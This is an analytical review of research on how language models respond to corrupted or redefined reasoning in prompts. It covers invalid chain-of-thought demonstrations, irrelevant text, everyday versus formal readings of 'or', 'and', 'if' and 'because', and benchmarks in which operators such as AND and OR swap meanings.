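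Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, extended the test to the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which were chosen because earlier models did worse than people on them. They gave Codex three demonstrations per task and edited the reasoning so that it was invalid but still reached the correct answer. Averaged over the tasks, Codex scored highest with valid reasoning, slightly lower with invalid reasoning, and lowest with answers alone.

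In one edited demonstration, Schaeffer and colleagues evaluate "not ((not not True))" by collapsing the run of NOTs into one, on the grounds that "English does not permit multiple negatives". The answer, False, is correct, but the rule works only when the number of NOTs in a row is odd. A model that followed it would evaluate "not not True" as False. Expressions with an even number of NOTs in a row could therefore have shown whether Codex learned the demonstrated meaning of NOT or kept the one from its training, but they scored each task as a whole.

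They also found errors in three of the prompts that earlier researchers had written as *valid* reasoning. One prompt multiplies −61 by −3 and gets 123, which is the right answer to the original question, but the product is 183. Evidently people can also overlook bad logic in a demonstration when the final answer is right.

### Copying the form, or already knowing how

One explanation for these results is that the model copies the form of the worked solutions it is shown. This is the position hypothesis applied to whole arguments instead of single words. Madaan et al. and Wang et al. lean towards a different explanation, that the model learned to solve such problems in training and the demonstrations only specify the task and the layout of the answer.

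Copying alone can't explain these results, because text-davinci-002 solved two problems in five after seeing useless arguments, and imitating the look of a solution doesn't solve a new word problem. Flan-PaLM, which had practised such problems in training, scored nearly the same however the demonstrations were damaged, which also suggests that models rely on existing skill. But a model can have the skill and copy the form as well. It is uncertain whether models learn any *rules* from the demonstrations. This matters for connectives because, if they don't, altering AND in a demonstration can't show whether they understand AND.

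A similar argument took place over classification. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave demonstrations random labels. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, correct labels mattered very little, while the range of possible labels, the format and the kind of text were important. Reversed labels, unlike random ones, contain a rule for a model to learn. *Learn to Select* (2025) reports that they can change performance substantially, more so for classifying reviews as positive or negative than for telling subjective sentences from objective ones. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) accepts in its summary of the field that randomizing labels sometimes does little and that models can learn new mappings from demonstrations.

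The existing-skill explanation, that demonstrations only bring out a skill the model already has, can be tested in three ways. If it is right, a clear instruction should bring out the skill without any demonstrations. Damaging the demonstrations should lower accuracy more on tasks that the model does poorly without them. The model should also keep ignoring a wrong rule when the demonstrations repeat it many times. If its answers change instead, it must be learning something from the content of the demonstrations.

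### What newer models take from demonstrations

The prediction about instructions has held up well in mathematics. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked models from 2024 to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Demonstrations at first appeared to improve reasoning on GSM8K, but they had only made the models more likely to put the answer last, and the scoring program scored the last number in the output instead of the number in the box. Once Cheng and colleagues fixed this, most of the recent models did at least as well without demonstrations.

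They also replaced every word in the demonstrations with "XXX", and in most settings the Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters lost little accuracy. But the older models LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B, which Yan and colleagues also tested, solved noticeably more problems with demonstrations than without them, even under the corrected scoring. This fits the drops that Yan and colleagues recorded for small models when they altered the connectives.

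Cheng and colleagues go too far in concluding that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations. LLaMA3.1-8B made 183 errors on GSM8K without demonstrations and 182 with eight, but only 91 errors were the same. A model that ignored the demonstrations would have made the same errors both times, because Cheng and colleagues always took the model's most probable next word instead of sampling.

The effect of a wrong rule depends on how often it appears in the prompt. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, swapped plus with minus and times with divided by in the demonstrations' reasoning, but kept the final answers correct. They used open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. With four or five demonstrations, the swap made very little difference, as in the earlier studies. With 40, accuracy on GSM8K fell by half.

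This is the closest parallel in mathematics to swapping AND and OR, and it suggests that Yan and colleagues might have seen larger effects with more than eight demonstrations. It does not show that the models were responding to the operators in particular. Accuracy on GSM8K also fell by nearly half with 40 demonstrations whose reasoning was correct but whose final answers were random numbers, so the models may have been responding to arithmetic errors of any kind. It is also unclear how the models used the exchanged signs. If "5 + 4 = 9" becomes "5 − 4 = 9", a model could treat the minus sign as plus and still get every answer right, while a model that copied the minus sign and then subtracted would get the answer wrong. The drop in accuracy suggests that the models did not usually reinterpret the signs consistently, but confirming this would require reading their calculations.

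Logic problems have so far shown less damage, though with fewer demonstrations. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports results on ProverQA, a set of logical reasoning problems, with eight demonstrations of which none, some or all were perturbed. On the easy problems, Qwen3.5-27B scored 98.0% with intact demonstrations, 97.6% with all eight perturbed and 96.5% with none, so the intact demonstrations added little that perturbation could remove. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are more informative because demonstrations helped it more. It scored 71.0% without demonstrations, 79.7% with intact ones and 80.1% with all eight perturbed, a gain of about nine points whether or not the demonstrations were intact.

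Demonstrations can hinder reasoning models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a case in which a model had to arrange the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22. The prompt included a solved example that used the same digits but asked for the smallest difference between two four-digit numbers. The model copied a step from the example, splitting the digits into two groups that each sum to about 18, and did not account for what divisibility by 22 requires. It clearly used the content of the demonstration, but matched it to the query by surface resemblance. Capable models can therefore still copy from demonstrations, which makes it harder to choose between the two explanations.

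Demonstrations still help current models a great deal when the task is otherwise unclear. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tests this by showing a model pairs such as a country and a sport, with the relation between them left blank, and asking it to complete a new pair. With the same number of examples, two Qwen models, with 235 billion and 30 billion parameters, were more accurate when the examples made the relation clear than when they left it ambiguous, as one would expect if demonstrations specify the task. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra answered without written reasoning on a task that involves tracking positions in a graph. Adding demonstrations improved its accuracy substantially, to more than 80% with 32 demonstrations, and the paper's controls rule out that the model was only eliminating wrong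 options.

### Irrelevant and misleading sentences

Base-9 addition is a good test of whether flawed demonstrations do more harm when a model is weak at the task. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, so 5 + 5 is written 11, and ordinary base-10 addition gives the wrong answer. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 three demonstrations of base-9 addition with extra sentences inserted into the reasoning. Some of these sentences were true but irrelevant, such as a remark that Earth has five oceans, and others were relevant but wrong, such as a sum done in base 10. The questions, correct steps and final answers stayed the same.

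On base-9 arithmetic, GPT-3.5 scored 46.4% with clean demonstrations, 32.1% with irrelevant sentences and 13.1% with inaccurate ones. The drop with inaccurate sentences is far larger than PaLM-62B's drop from "5 + 4 = 7" in ordinary arithmetic. On questions about family relationships, which require more familiar knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored 45.7%, 42.7% and 32.8%, respectively. The contrast fits the existing-skill explanation, under which GPT-3.5 had to rely on the demonstrations for base 9, so errors in them mattered. The base-10 sentences may have done extra harm by reinforcing a habit the model already had. Zhou and colleagues tested a model from 2023, so the size of these losses is weak evidence about current models.

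Inserting sentences also makes the prompt longer, and length alone can lower accuracy. In one experiment in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), accuracy fell from 68.10% to 26.50% when solved examples retrieved for their relevance replaced random ones. It returned to about 68% when the number of retrieved examples was reduced to keep the prompt within its original length. Exchanging AND for OR has the advantage of leaving the length almost unchanged.

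Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested how irrelevant text affects recent models by placing about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of meaningless letter strings before each question. They collected 20 answers per question with the strings and 20 without, then subtracted the amount of change that random variation alone would produce. The figures below are for MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, with the models' reasoning switched off.

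| Model | Accuracy without the strings | Change in average accuracy | Average change per question, up or down | Average loss on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 points | 2.4 points | 10.0 points |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 points | 4.6 points | 26.2 points |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 points | 8.3 points | 47.3 points |

Meaningless text barely changed gpt-5.5's average accuracy, but it made the model noticeably better or worse on some questions. The affected questions differed between models. Even ten tokens of nonsense had a measurable effect. Turning on a low level of reasoning made gpt-5.4 much steadier, though its accuracy still dropped on some questions.

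Zhang and colleagues put their text before the question, not inside demonstrations. One of the four kinds of text they compared was 20 rounds of unrelated questions and answers from the same test, which resemble a few-shot prompt. This kind caused the largest average change per question, and they suspect the reason is its resemblance to the real task.

These results make flip rates harder to interpret in experiments on connectives. If answers flip when APPLE replaces AND, the flips alone don't show that AND mattered, because meaningless text elsewhere in the prompt can also flip answers. An experimenter needs to compare the flip rate with the rate after an edit that disturbs the prompt equally but leaves the connectives unchanged.

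### When damaged reasoning is training data

All the experiments so far put the damaged text in the prompt and kept the model's weights fixed. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model on damaged solutions, then tested it on intact questions with no demonstrations in the prompt. The "demonstrations" in their title are training data, so their results concern what a model can learn from flawed reasoning, not how it responds to a flawed prompt.

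They took 4,618 long solutions to math problems, written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different versions of them. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests. (The paper prints an average of 56.7% for the model without additional training, but the four scores it lists average 54.2%.)

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 54.2% |
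| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted | 49.5% |
| Steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The comparison between wrong answers and shuffled steps supports this. But the model scored only 2.7% when every digit was randomized, even though the steps stayed in order, so content evidently matters once too little of it is left. The most damaging "structural" edit also changes content, since a step taken from another solution may come from a different branch of mathematics. In all three structural edits, steps no longer follow from the ones before them. This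 resembles Wang and colleagues' finding that irrelevance and disorder in a prompt did more harm than invalid logic.

The row for "wait" and "but" is the study's closest evidence on connectives. Removing these words lowered the score by 3.3 points, but removing only a fifth of them lowered it by 4.0, so the difference could easily be noise. Two of the four tests are also very small, with 30 and 40 questions. The model seems to have learned from the reasoning without the words that marked its changes of direction.

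The model could also learn the words without the reasoning. After training on shuffled steps, it began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. It had learned from the shuffled solutions that these words often come first, and it used them without the relation they normally express. This is a very clear case of a model following position without meaning, but it arose only after training on thousands of scrambled solutions.

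## BECAUSE and the everyday meanings of connectives

The experiments so far mostly damaged text that an experimenter could check by arithmetic or with a truth table. BECAUSE has no truth table, so an experimenter has to test it in other ways, such as asking which of two events explains the other, or what must be true if a speaker uses "because" correctly.

### Dirty cars and colliding balls

Hobbhahn and Lieberum (2022), in *Investigating causal understanding in LLMs*, tested four sizes of GPT-3 on pairs of sentences such as "I washed the car because my car got dirty" and "My car got dirty because I washed the car". The model had to copy out the one that stated cause and effect correctly. A related task without a connective presented "My car got dirty" and "I washed the car" as separate sentences and asked which caused the other.

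These tasks depend on knowing why people wash cars. To rely less on such knowledge, Hobbhahn and Lieberum also described chains of collisions, one sentence per event. In one, a blue ball hits a red one, the red one hits a green one, and the green one drops into a hole. The model had to identify which ball started the chain, which was second, or which fell into the hole. In another version, nonsense words such as "schleep" and "blubb" replaced the words for the balls.

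A model could do well on all of these by noticing where the answer usually is. If the correct BECAUSE sentence always comes first, copying the first sentence is enough. Hobbhahn and Lieberum therefore varied the order in the demonstrations and in the query separately, which for the BECAUSE items gives four combinations:

| Correct sentence in the demonstrations | Correct sentence in the query | Result of copying the position |
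|---|---|---|
| first | first | right |
| second | second | right |
| first | second | wrong |
| second | first | wrong |

When the demonstrations and the query used different orders, the average accuracy of text-davinci-002, the largest model, was about 20 percentage points lower, with either one or five demonstrations. Reversing the order in both made little difference, so the reversed order itself was not a problem once the model had seen an example of it. The mismatch seemed to lower accuracy more on the sentences about everyday causes than on those with balls or nonsense words.

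A model that relied only on position would have got nearly every mismatched BECAUSE item wrong. A 20-point drop suggests that position influenced some answers and content influenced others. The average may understate the influence of position, because on some questions copying the position still gives the right answer. For instance, the sentence about the ball falling into the hole comes last in both orders.

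If the model was copying positions, more demonstrations should have lowered its score. It scored lower with five demonstrations than with one only when the demonstrations used the reversed order and the query used the normal order. Hobbhahn and Lieberum call this mild support for the idea that extra examples "baited" the model into attending to form, but they report no statistical tests of the difference. With longer chains of five balls, a mismatch between the order in the demonstrations and the query sometimes seemed to help on questions about later balls, which they could not explain.

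They also asked readers not to treat the study as a "gotcha", and expected later models to solve such tasks based on content. The workshop version, by Hobbhahn, Lieberum and Seiler, concludes only that language models "don't solely base their predictions on content", which is a fair reading of results from a model that is now four years old.

Even a perfect score on the BECAUSE items would be weak evidence that a model follows the meaning of BECAUSE. Both options contain the word, and a model could choose the right one because people write more often about washing dirty cars than about dirtying cars by washing them.

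### Inferring what a fep is

The invented names in WUGNECTIVES remove that shortcut. In one item, Lucy says, "Even though I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer feps to geks", and the model must say whether feps are leafy vegetables. The answer is yes, since "even though" signals that her preference goes against her dislike. With "because", the answer would be no. The answer also depends on ordinary words such as "hate" and "prefer".

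Brubaker and colleagues wrote 740 statements of this sort using 41 connectives, and combined each with 12 wordings of the question to make 8,880 items. Besides preferences, the items cover category membership ("I like wugs, for example, daxes are nice" implies that daxes are wugs) and the order of invented events such as Wugfest and Daxday. Each item has two possible answers, so random guessing would get 50% right. They tested 17 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, including one reasoning model made by training Qwen2.5-14B on the written reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1.

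The models did better with causal connectives than with concessive ones, such as "although", which deny an expected link. Thirteen of the 17 models scored at least five points above chance both on connectives that introduce a reason ("because") and on those that introduce a result ("therefore"), but only the reasoning model exceeded 75% on both. All 17 scored at about chance on concessive connectives.

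A model that ignored the connective and treated every link as causal would get the causal items right and the concessive ones wrong. Overall, scores on concessive items were higher than that, but they often fell below 50% when "although" or "even though" opened the sentence. This pattern is consistent with the models sometimes treating "although" as "because", or detecting only that a connective was there. The concessive items may also be harder, since Brubaker and colleagues note that people find concessive connectives more difficult to process than causal ones.

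Results on the other types were mixed. Most models were at chance on category membership, though the reasoning model reached 82%. Accuracy averaged 53% with "for instance" and 63% with "for example", two phrases that are presumably very common in training data. Across all 41 connectives, accuracy did not correlate significantly with how often the connective occurs in a large collection of training text.

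High scores on the order of events can be misleading, because with connectives such as "before" and "then", the event mentioned first usually happened first. A program that always chose the event mentioned first would score 92.5% on these items but 56.4% on items with connectives such as "after" and "once", so the second group is a better test. *Burn After Reading* (2025) reports a related bias in models that process images. They judged the order of events in a series of pictures more accurately with "before" and "then" than with "after" and "earlier", which mention the later event first.

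Larger models had no consistent advantage on the invented names. When Brubaker and colleagues replaced these names with those of real things, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale", accuracy rose and larger models generally did better. But a model can say that mangos are fruits without reading the sentence. If the experiment had used only real things, the larger models' greater knowledge would have looked like a better grasp of connectives. Accuracy rose least for concessive connectives, especially in models under 8 billion parameters. A model could know the answers to these questions in advance too, so the concessive sentence may have led some models to answer wrongly where they would otherwise have been right.

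Some of the answers are open to dispute. A festival can go ahead even though another one starts the following day, but Brubaker and colleagues treat "Wugfest happened even though Daxday took place" as implying that Daxday started first, and take the models' poor scores on "even though" here as further evidence of trouble with concession. The preference items are safer because they use properties that a thing either has or lacks, such as being an island. The inference fails with a property that comes in degrees, since someone who loves tall buildings but prefers Austin to New York doesn't have to think that Austin has no tall buildings.

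The reasoning model's advantage is also hard to interpret, because it could come from the model's training, from writing out its reasoning before answering, or from both. Brubaker and colleagues read the other models' answers directly from their next-word probabilities, so those models couldn't reason in writing first. No model had more than 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

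### What "or", "and" and "if" suggest

AND and OR have exact truth tables, but people regularly infer more from them than the tables contain. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) starts from the common observation that logical symbols seem to differ in meaning from their everyday counterparts. He argues that the words can keep their simple logical meanings while listeners infer the rest by assuming the speaker is trying to be helpful. He calls this indirectly conveyed meaning an implicature.

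"John is going to invite Mary or Jane to the prom" suggests that he will not invite both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* compares this with a sentence saying that Jane will visit "France or Germany this summer" and will in fact drive through both. The second half removes the suggestion of "not both" without contradicting the first half, which is some evidence that "not both" is not part of the meaning of "or". But adding "or both" after "Mary or Jane" seems no more redundant than adding "but not both", and some philosophers hold that "or" has two senses, so the matter is not settled. On either view, a person who concludes that John will invite only one of them has understood the sentence, even though that conclusion does not follow from inclusive OR.

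"And" can suggest an order in time. *Cooperation in Online Conversations* gives the pair "They took a shower and went out" and "They went out and took a shower", which have the same truth table but suggest different orders of events. Bianchi (2013), in *Implicating*, explains Grice's view that listeners infer the order because they expect people to tell events in sequence, and that the order is not part of any meaning of "and". Children seem to learn to make this inference over time. Pandia, Cong and Ettinger (2021), in *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives*, cite research in which older children and adults took "and" to mean "and then" more often than younger children did. So a model that treats "and" strictly as a truth table would miss an inference that competent speakers make.

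The same expectation complicates the experiment with the balls. Its reversed version first mentions the red ball hitting the green one, then the blue ball hitting the red one. The intended answer to "Which ball started the chain?" is blue, but someone who assumes the sentences follow the order of events could reasonably answer red. Without demonstrations, reversing the order lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy considerably on the balls and nonsense words. Hobbhahn and Lieberum suggest that the model often gave the first answer of the right kind, but assuming that events are told in order would produce the same mistake. The BECAUSE sentences avoid this problem, since "because" marks which event explains the other in either clause order.

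"If" departs from its truth table in a different way. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Someone who knows that George is not driving could therefore truthfully say "If George is driving, he will be late", though it would be odd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), Grice thought the sentence was true but unhelpful, because the speaker could simply have said that George is not driving. The entry adds that this explanation doesn't extend easily to longer sentences, such as reports of what Mary believes about George.

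### Which reading reasoning models choose

These differences leave an experimenter with two possible answer keys, one formal and one everyday. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested which one models follow. They wrote 20 problems for each of ten patterns of inference and asked whether a conclusion follows from its premises, with "yes", "no" and "undetermined" as the options. The two keys agree on four patterns and disagree on six. Four of the six depend on "or" or "if":

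| Inference | Formal logic | Everyday reading |
|---|---|---|
| You ought to recycle the bottle. Therefore, you ought to recycle it or incinerate it at home. | yes | no |
| 2 + 2 is not 5. Therefore, if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is parked outside. | yes | no |
| You may have cake or fruit. Therefore, you may have cake. | no | yes |
| It might be raining or snowing. Therefore, it might be raining. | no | yes |

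The other two concern "may" and "might" on their own. For instance, the step from "You may take the train" to "You may also not take the train" counts as valid under the everyday key.

All four reasoning models scored 100% where the keys agreed. Where the keys disagreed, the models usually followed formal logic. On average, they gave the everyday answer to 1.3% of the problems like the one about the blue car and 36.3% of those like the one about cake. Models without reasoning training, when told to work step by step, gave the everyday answer to an average of 40.0% and 80.0%, respectively.

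Ozeki and colleagues then added instructions. The everyday instruction told models to consider what people would naturally infer. The formal one told them to use strict formal logic and ignore conversational interpretations. The "meta" instruction told them to decide whether the two kinds of reasoning diverge in a given case, then use the more appropriate one. The scores below are the share of formal answers minus the share of everyday answers on the six disputed patterns, so +1 means all answers were formal and −1 means all were everyday. The last three models had no reasoning training but worked step by step.

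| Model | No added instruction | Everyday | Formal | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.62 | −0.04 | +0.99 | +0.60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +0.75 | −0.01 | +0.97 | +0.40 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | +0.36 | −0.50 | +0.86 | −0.48 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | +0.45 | −0.52 | +0.99 | +0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.41 | −0.51 | −0.13 | −0.30 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | −0.12 | −0.37 | +0.84 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | −0.27 | −0.65 | +0.95 | −0.25 |

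Ozeki and colleagues conclude that instructions give only limited control over reasoning models, particularly in the everyday direction. No model came close to −1, but the everyday instruction moved the reasoning models by 0.66 to 0.97, more than it moved any of the others, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think ended closer to the everyday key than its counterpart without reasoning training. The reasoning models seem able to use either reading and to adopt the formal one by default. That default is defensible when the question is whether one statement "follows from" another, which sounds like a question from a logic class.

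It is also unclear whether −1 is the right target. Ozeki and colleagues based the everyday key on the literature in logic and linguistics rather than on a survey, and they say that its agreement with human judgements is an open question. Many people would probably hesitate over whether permission to take the train implies permission not to take it. Responses to the meta instruction are even harder to score, because nothing in a problem about cake or fruit indicates which kind of reasoning is more appropriate.

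The everyday answer can also come from reasoning that has little to do with the connective. Qwen3-30B-Instruct rejected the inference about the bottle partly because burning plastic at home is bad for health and the environment, but that isn't why the inference sounds wrong. Concluding "You ought to post the letter or read it aloud" from "You ought to post the letter" sounds just as strange, even though reading a letter aloud is harmless. By contrast, Qwen3-30B-Thinking accepted a conditional about the Eiffel Tower being in London by rewriting "if P then Q" as "not P or Q" and noting that P is false. The model applied the formal definition of "if" correctly, although the result sounds absurd. Behaviour like this is hard to reconcile with the position hypothesis.

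Ozeki and colleagues compared models that differ in their training. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang et al., 2026) made a more controlled comparison by changing mainly how long the same model thinks before it answers. One question was whether a speaker who says "or" believes "not both". Qwen3-32B was 46.5 percentage points less likely to say yes when it thought at full length, and GPT-5 was 18.8 points less likely at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort. Of 40 open reasoning models, 30 became more literal about "or", about "some" (which suggests "not all"), or about both.

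The models did pick up the suggestion at first. When Kou and colleagues cut off Qwen3-14B's reasoning after 128 tokens and made it answer, it chose "not both" 18.8 points more often than with no reasoning. By the end of its reasoning, it chose "not both" only 0.3% of the time. Reasoning did not make models worse at inferring implied meaning in general. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B improved by 17.5 points at understanding indirect answers to questions in one dataset.

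There were exceptions, and some results depended on the question's format. When the options were yes and no, Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared to read "or" as "not both" more often with more thinking, although the difference could have been due to chance. With three options, it did so less often with more thinking.

In experiments that exchange AND and OR, an apparent improvement in logic may therefore be a change of interpretation. Suppose both parts of an OR statement are true. A model that answers quickly may call the statement false because it takes "or" to exclude "both", then call it true after longer reasoning. Scoring by the truth table for inclusive OR would count the second answer as an improvement, even though both readings may have been available to the model from the start. Putting the connective in the condition of a rule, as in the alarm example, avoids much of this problem, because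 few people would take "If you are cold or hungry, come inside" to exclude someone who is both.

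## Giving an operator a new or specified meaning in the prompt

An experiment can show whether a model follows the meaning a prompt gives an operator or the one it learned in training only if the two meanings conflict. Yan and colleagues tested such a conflict with AND and OR in 2024, but they counted the words the models wrote. Two benchmarks from 2026 instead score models' conclusions, using software to work out the right answer under each meaning.

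### A language whose plus sign can subtract

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PLSemanticsBench, a benchmark that gives models a program and a full set of rules for running it. The programs are written in a simplified version of C, with whole-number variables, arithmetic, comparisons, AND, OR, NOT, if-else statements and loops. The model works through the program itself and reports the final value of every variable. An answer is counted as wrong if any value is wrong.

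The rules come in three versions. In the standard version, every symbol means what it means in C. In the exchanged version, familiar operators swap meanings in pairs: plus with minus, multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and `&&` (AND) with `||` (OR). NOT and the remainder sign keep their meanings. In the unfamiliar version, letters from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords but have the standard meanings.

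Here is a two-line program in this style:

```
x = (6 + 2);
if ((x > 5) && (x < 7)) { y = 1; } else { y = 0; };
```

| Rules | x | First comparison | Second comparison | Joined by `&&` | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 8 is greater than 5: true | 8 is less than 7: false | AND: false | 0 |
| Exchanged | 4 | 4 is less than 5: true | 4 is greater than 7: false | OR: true | 1 |

A model that made every exchange except the one for `&&` would get x right but still answer that y is 0. In the unfamiliar version, the first line might read `x = (6 ★ 2);`, where ★ stands in for the Caucasian Albanian letter that means "plus". (The benchmark also replaces the equals sign.) The answers are again 8 and 0, but a model has to use the rules to know what ★ does.

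Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two formal notations. The K version has 36 rules, and the small-step semantics version has 78 because it splits each operation into smaller steps. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the benchmark, includes the K rule for addition. In simplified form, the rule turns `I1 + I2` into `I1 +Int I2`, where `+Int` is ordinary addition of whole numbers. When the meanings are exchanged, the rule turns `I1 - I2` into `I1 +Int I2` instead.

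It is unclear whether the programs themselves also changed. Thimmaiah and colleagues mention "transformed" programs in describing their workflow, but write elsewhere that the programs stay identical. If the text stays the same, exchanging the operators changes what the program does, and a loop that should run ten times may never start or never stop. If they rewrote the programs to match, the example above would become:

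```
x = (6 - 2);
if ((x < 5) || (x > 7)) { y = 1; } else { y = 0; };
```

Under the exchanged rules, this gives 8 and 0, the same as the original, while a reader who kept the old meanings would answer 4 and 1. Rewriting the program makes the comparison fairer, because all three versions then require the same calculation. It also seems the more likely procedure, because Marinov and colleagues write that their models received the transformed program. Whether or not the program is rewritten, the old meanings usually lead to a wrong answer.

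The prompt also includes one solved example, which adds a = 10 and b = 23 to get 33. Its template has a slot for the addition operator, so the version with exchanged operators presumably shows `a - b` giving 33. The prompt would then demonstrate the new meaning of the minus sign as well as stating it. This probably doesn't weaken the effect of the stated rules. When Goworek and Dubossarsky redefined ordinary words, a later sentence that followed the redefinition left its effect almost unchanged. A sentence that used the redefined word in its old sense weakened the effect, and one that implied the reverse redefinition overturned it. An example in which minus still meant subtraction might therefore have weakened the effect of the rules.

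### Exchanged symbols do more damage than unfamiliar ones

The table shows the percentage of programs for which each model got every final value right. The 162 programs were written by humans and have a median length of 19 lines. The first three score columns are for the K notation.

| Model | Standard | Exchanged | Unfamiliar | Exchanged, small-step rules | Unfamiliar, small-step rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
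| Llama-3.3 70B with chain of thought | 75 | 3 | 56 | 2 | 48 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 | 98 | 100 |

o3-mini lost 59 points from exchanged symbols and 16 from unfamiliar ones, and every other model in the table except Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost more from the exchange. Under the position hypothesis, the two versions should be about equally hard, because a minus sign and a Caucasian Albanian letter fill an operator's place equally well. If either version were harder, one would expect it to be the one with unfamiliar letters.

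The association hypothesis explains this. Models have already learned a meaning for the plus sign, and that meaning gives the wrong value in the exchanged version. An unfamiliar letter has no learned meaning to interfere with the rules. The meaning hypothesis predicts little loss of accuracy in either version, which fits Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on these programs.

The scores with unfamiliar symbols are evidence against the position hypothesis even without the comparison. Llama-3.3 70B ran 56% of the programs correctly, which it couldn't have done by registering only that each operator was there. It may have guessed some operators from context, since a symbol between a loop counter and the number 1 is probably a plus or minus sign, but it had to find the others in the rules.

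Chain-of-thought prompting raised Llama-3.3 70B's score from 29% to 75% with standard meanings and from 12% to 56% with unfamiliar symbols, but with exchanged meanings the score went from 4% to 3%. Reasoning step by step doesn't help if the model adds wherever a plus sign has been redefined to mean subtraction.

Thimmaiah and colleagues report accuracy but not how many wrong answers were exactly what the old meanings give, which would be more direct evidence. Scores of 2 or 3% are about what we would expect from a model that always used the old meanings, if a few programs end the same way under both sets of rules. GPT-5-mini scored 79%, and its errors could come from occasional lapses into the old meanings or from other slips under unusual rules.

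Models split each letter into several tokens, so the median human-written program grows from 81 tokens to 142. The extra length should make the unfamiliar version harder, so it can't explain why the exchanged version lowered accuracy more. Thimmaiah and colleagues also tried symbols that are one token each, and accuracy did not improve, but they ran this check only on GPT-4o-mini. Its score with chain of thought, the original letters and K rules is 18.1% in the check and 38% in the main results, a difference they don't explain.

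### Reading a rule and using it

Thimmaiah and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test beforehand whether the models understood the notation, since misunderstanding it could have explained their failures. A model saw a description in plain English and picked the matching rule from five, or saw a rule and picked the description. The wrong options usually concerned the same operator or a similar one. Most models scored close to 100%, including on the exchanged rules. The main exceptions were GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-Inst 14B, which scored only about 80 to 90% when choosing among the small-step rules.

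Many models could therefore recognise the rule that a minus sign means addition, but still subtract when they met one in a program. However, the check is easier than the task because it presents one rule at a time and points the model to it. In a program, the model must recall the new meaning at every operator without a reminder.

The notation used for the rules also affects the scores. With exchanged meanings, QwQ 32B scored 71% in K and 7% in the small-step notation, although it scored 98% in both with standard meanings. This may be because K marks the built-in operation separately, as `+Int`, while a small-step rule uses the plain mathematical sign, so the same sign has two meanings in one rule. But o3-mini did better with the small-step rules (63%) than with K (41%), so this is at best a partial explanation. The scores didn't vary enough between repeated runs to account for either gap.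 Results from a single notation therefore can't establish whether a model can override a learned meaning.

The arithmetic, comparison and logical operators all changed together, so these scores don't show how much of the loss comes from exchanging AND (`&&`) and OR (`||`). Exchanging only those two, in programs where they decide the result, would measure it.

### What longer programs add

Gemini 2.5 Pro's near-perfect scores fell on longer programs. Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested models on 165 randomly generated programs with a median length of 794 lines. Under K rules, Gemini scored 69% with standard meanings, 26% with exchanged meanings and 49% with unfamiliar symbols. GPT-5-mini scored 51%, 14% and 23% in the same conditions. On programs of intermediate length, which a language model had translated from C++, Gemini scored 94%, 85% and 91%.

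The 26% score understates how often Gemini followed the new meanings, because one lapse can make a final value wrong, and one wrong final value makes the whole answer wrong. Gemini got 94% of individual variables right with standard meanings, 53% with exchanged meanings and 85% with unfamiliar symbols. These figures somewhat overstate how well it did, since some variables never depend on an exchanged operator. Gemini almost always follows the new meanings in short programs, but the old ones apparently still influence it, and a long program has many more places where they can cause an error.

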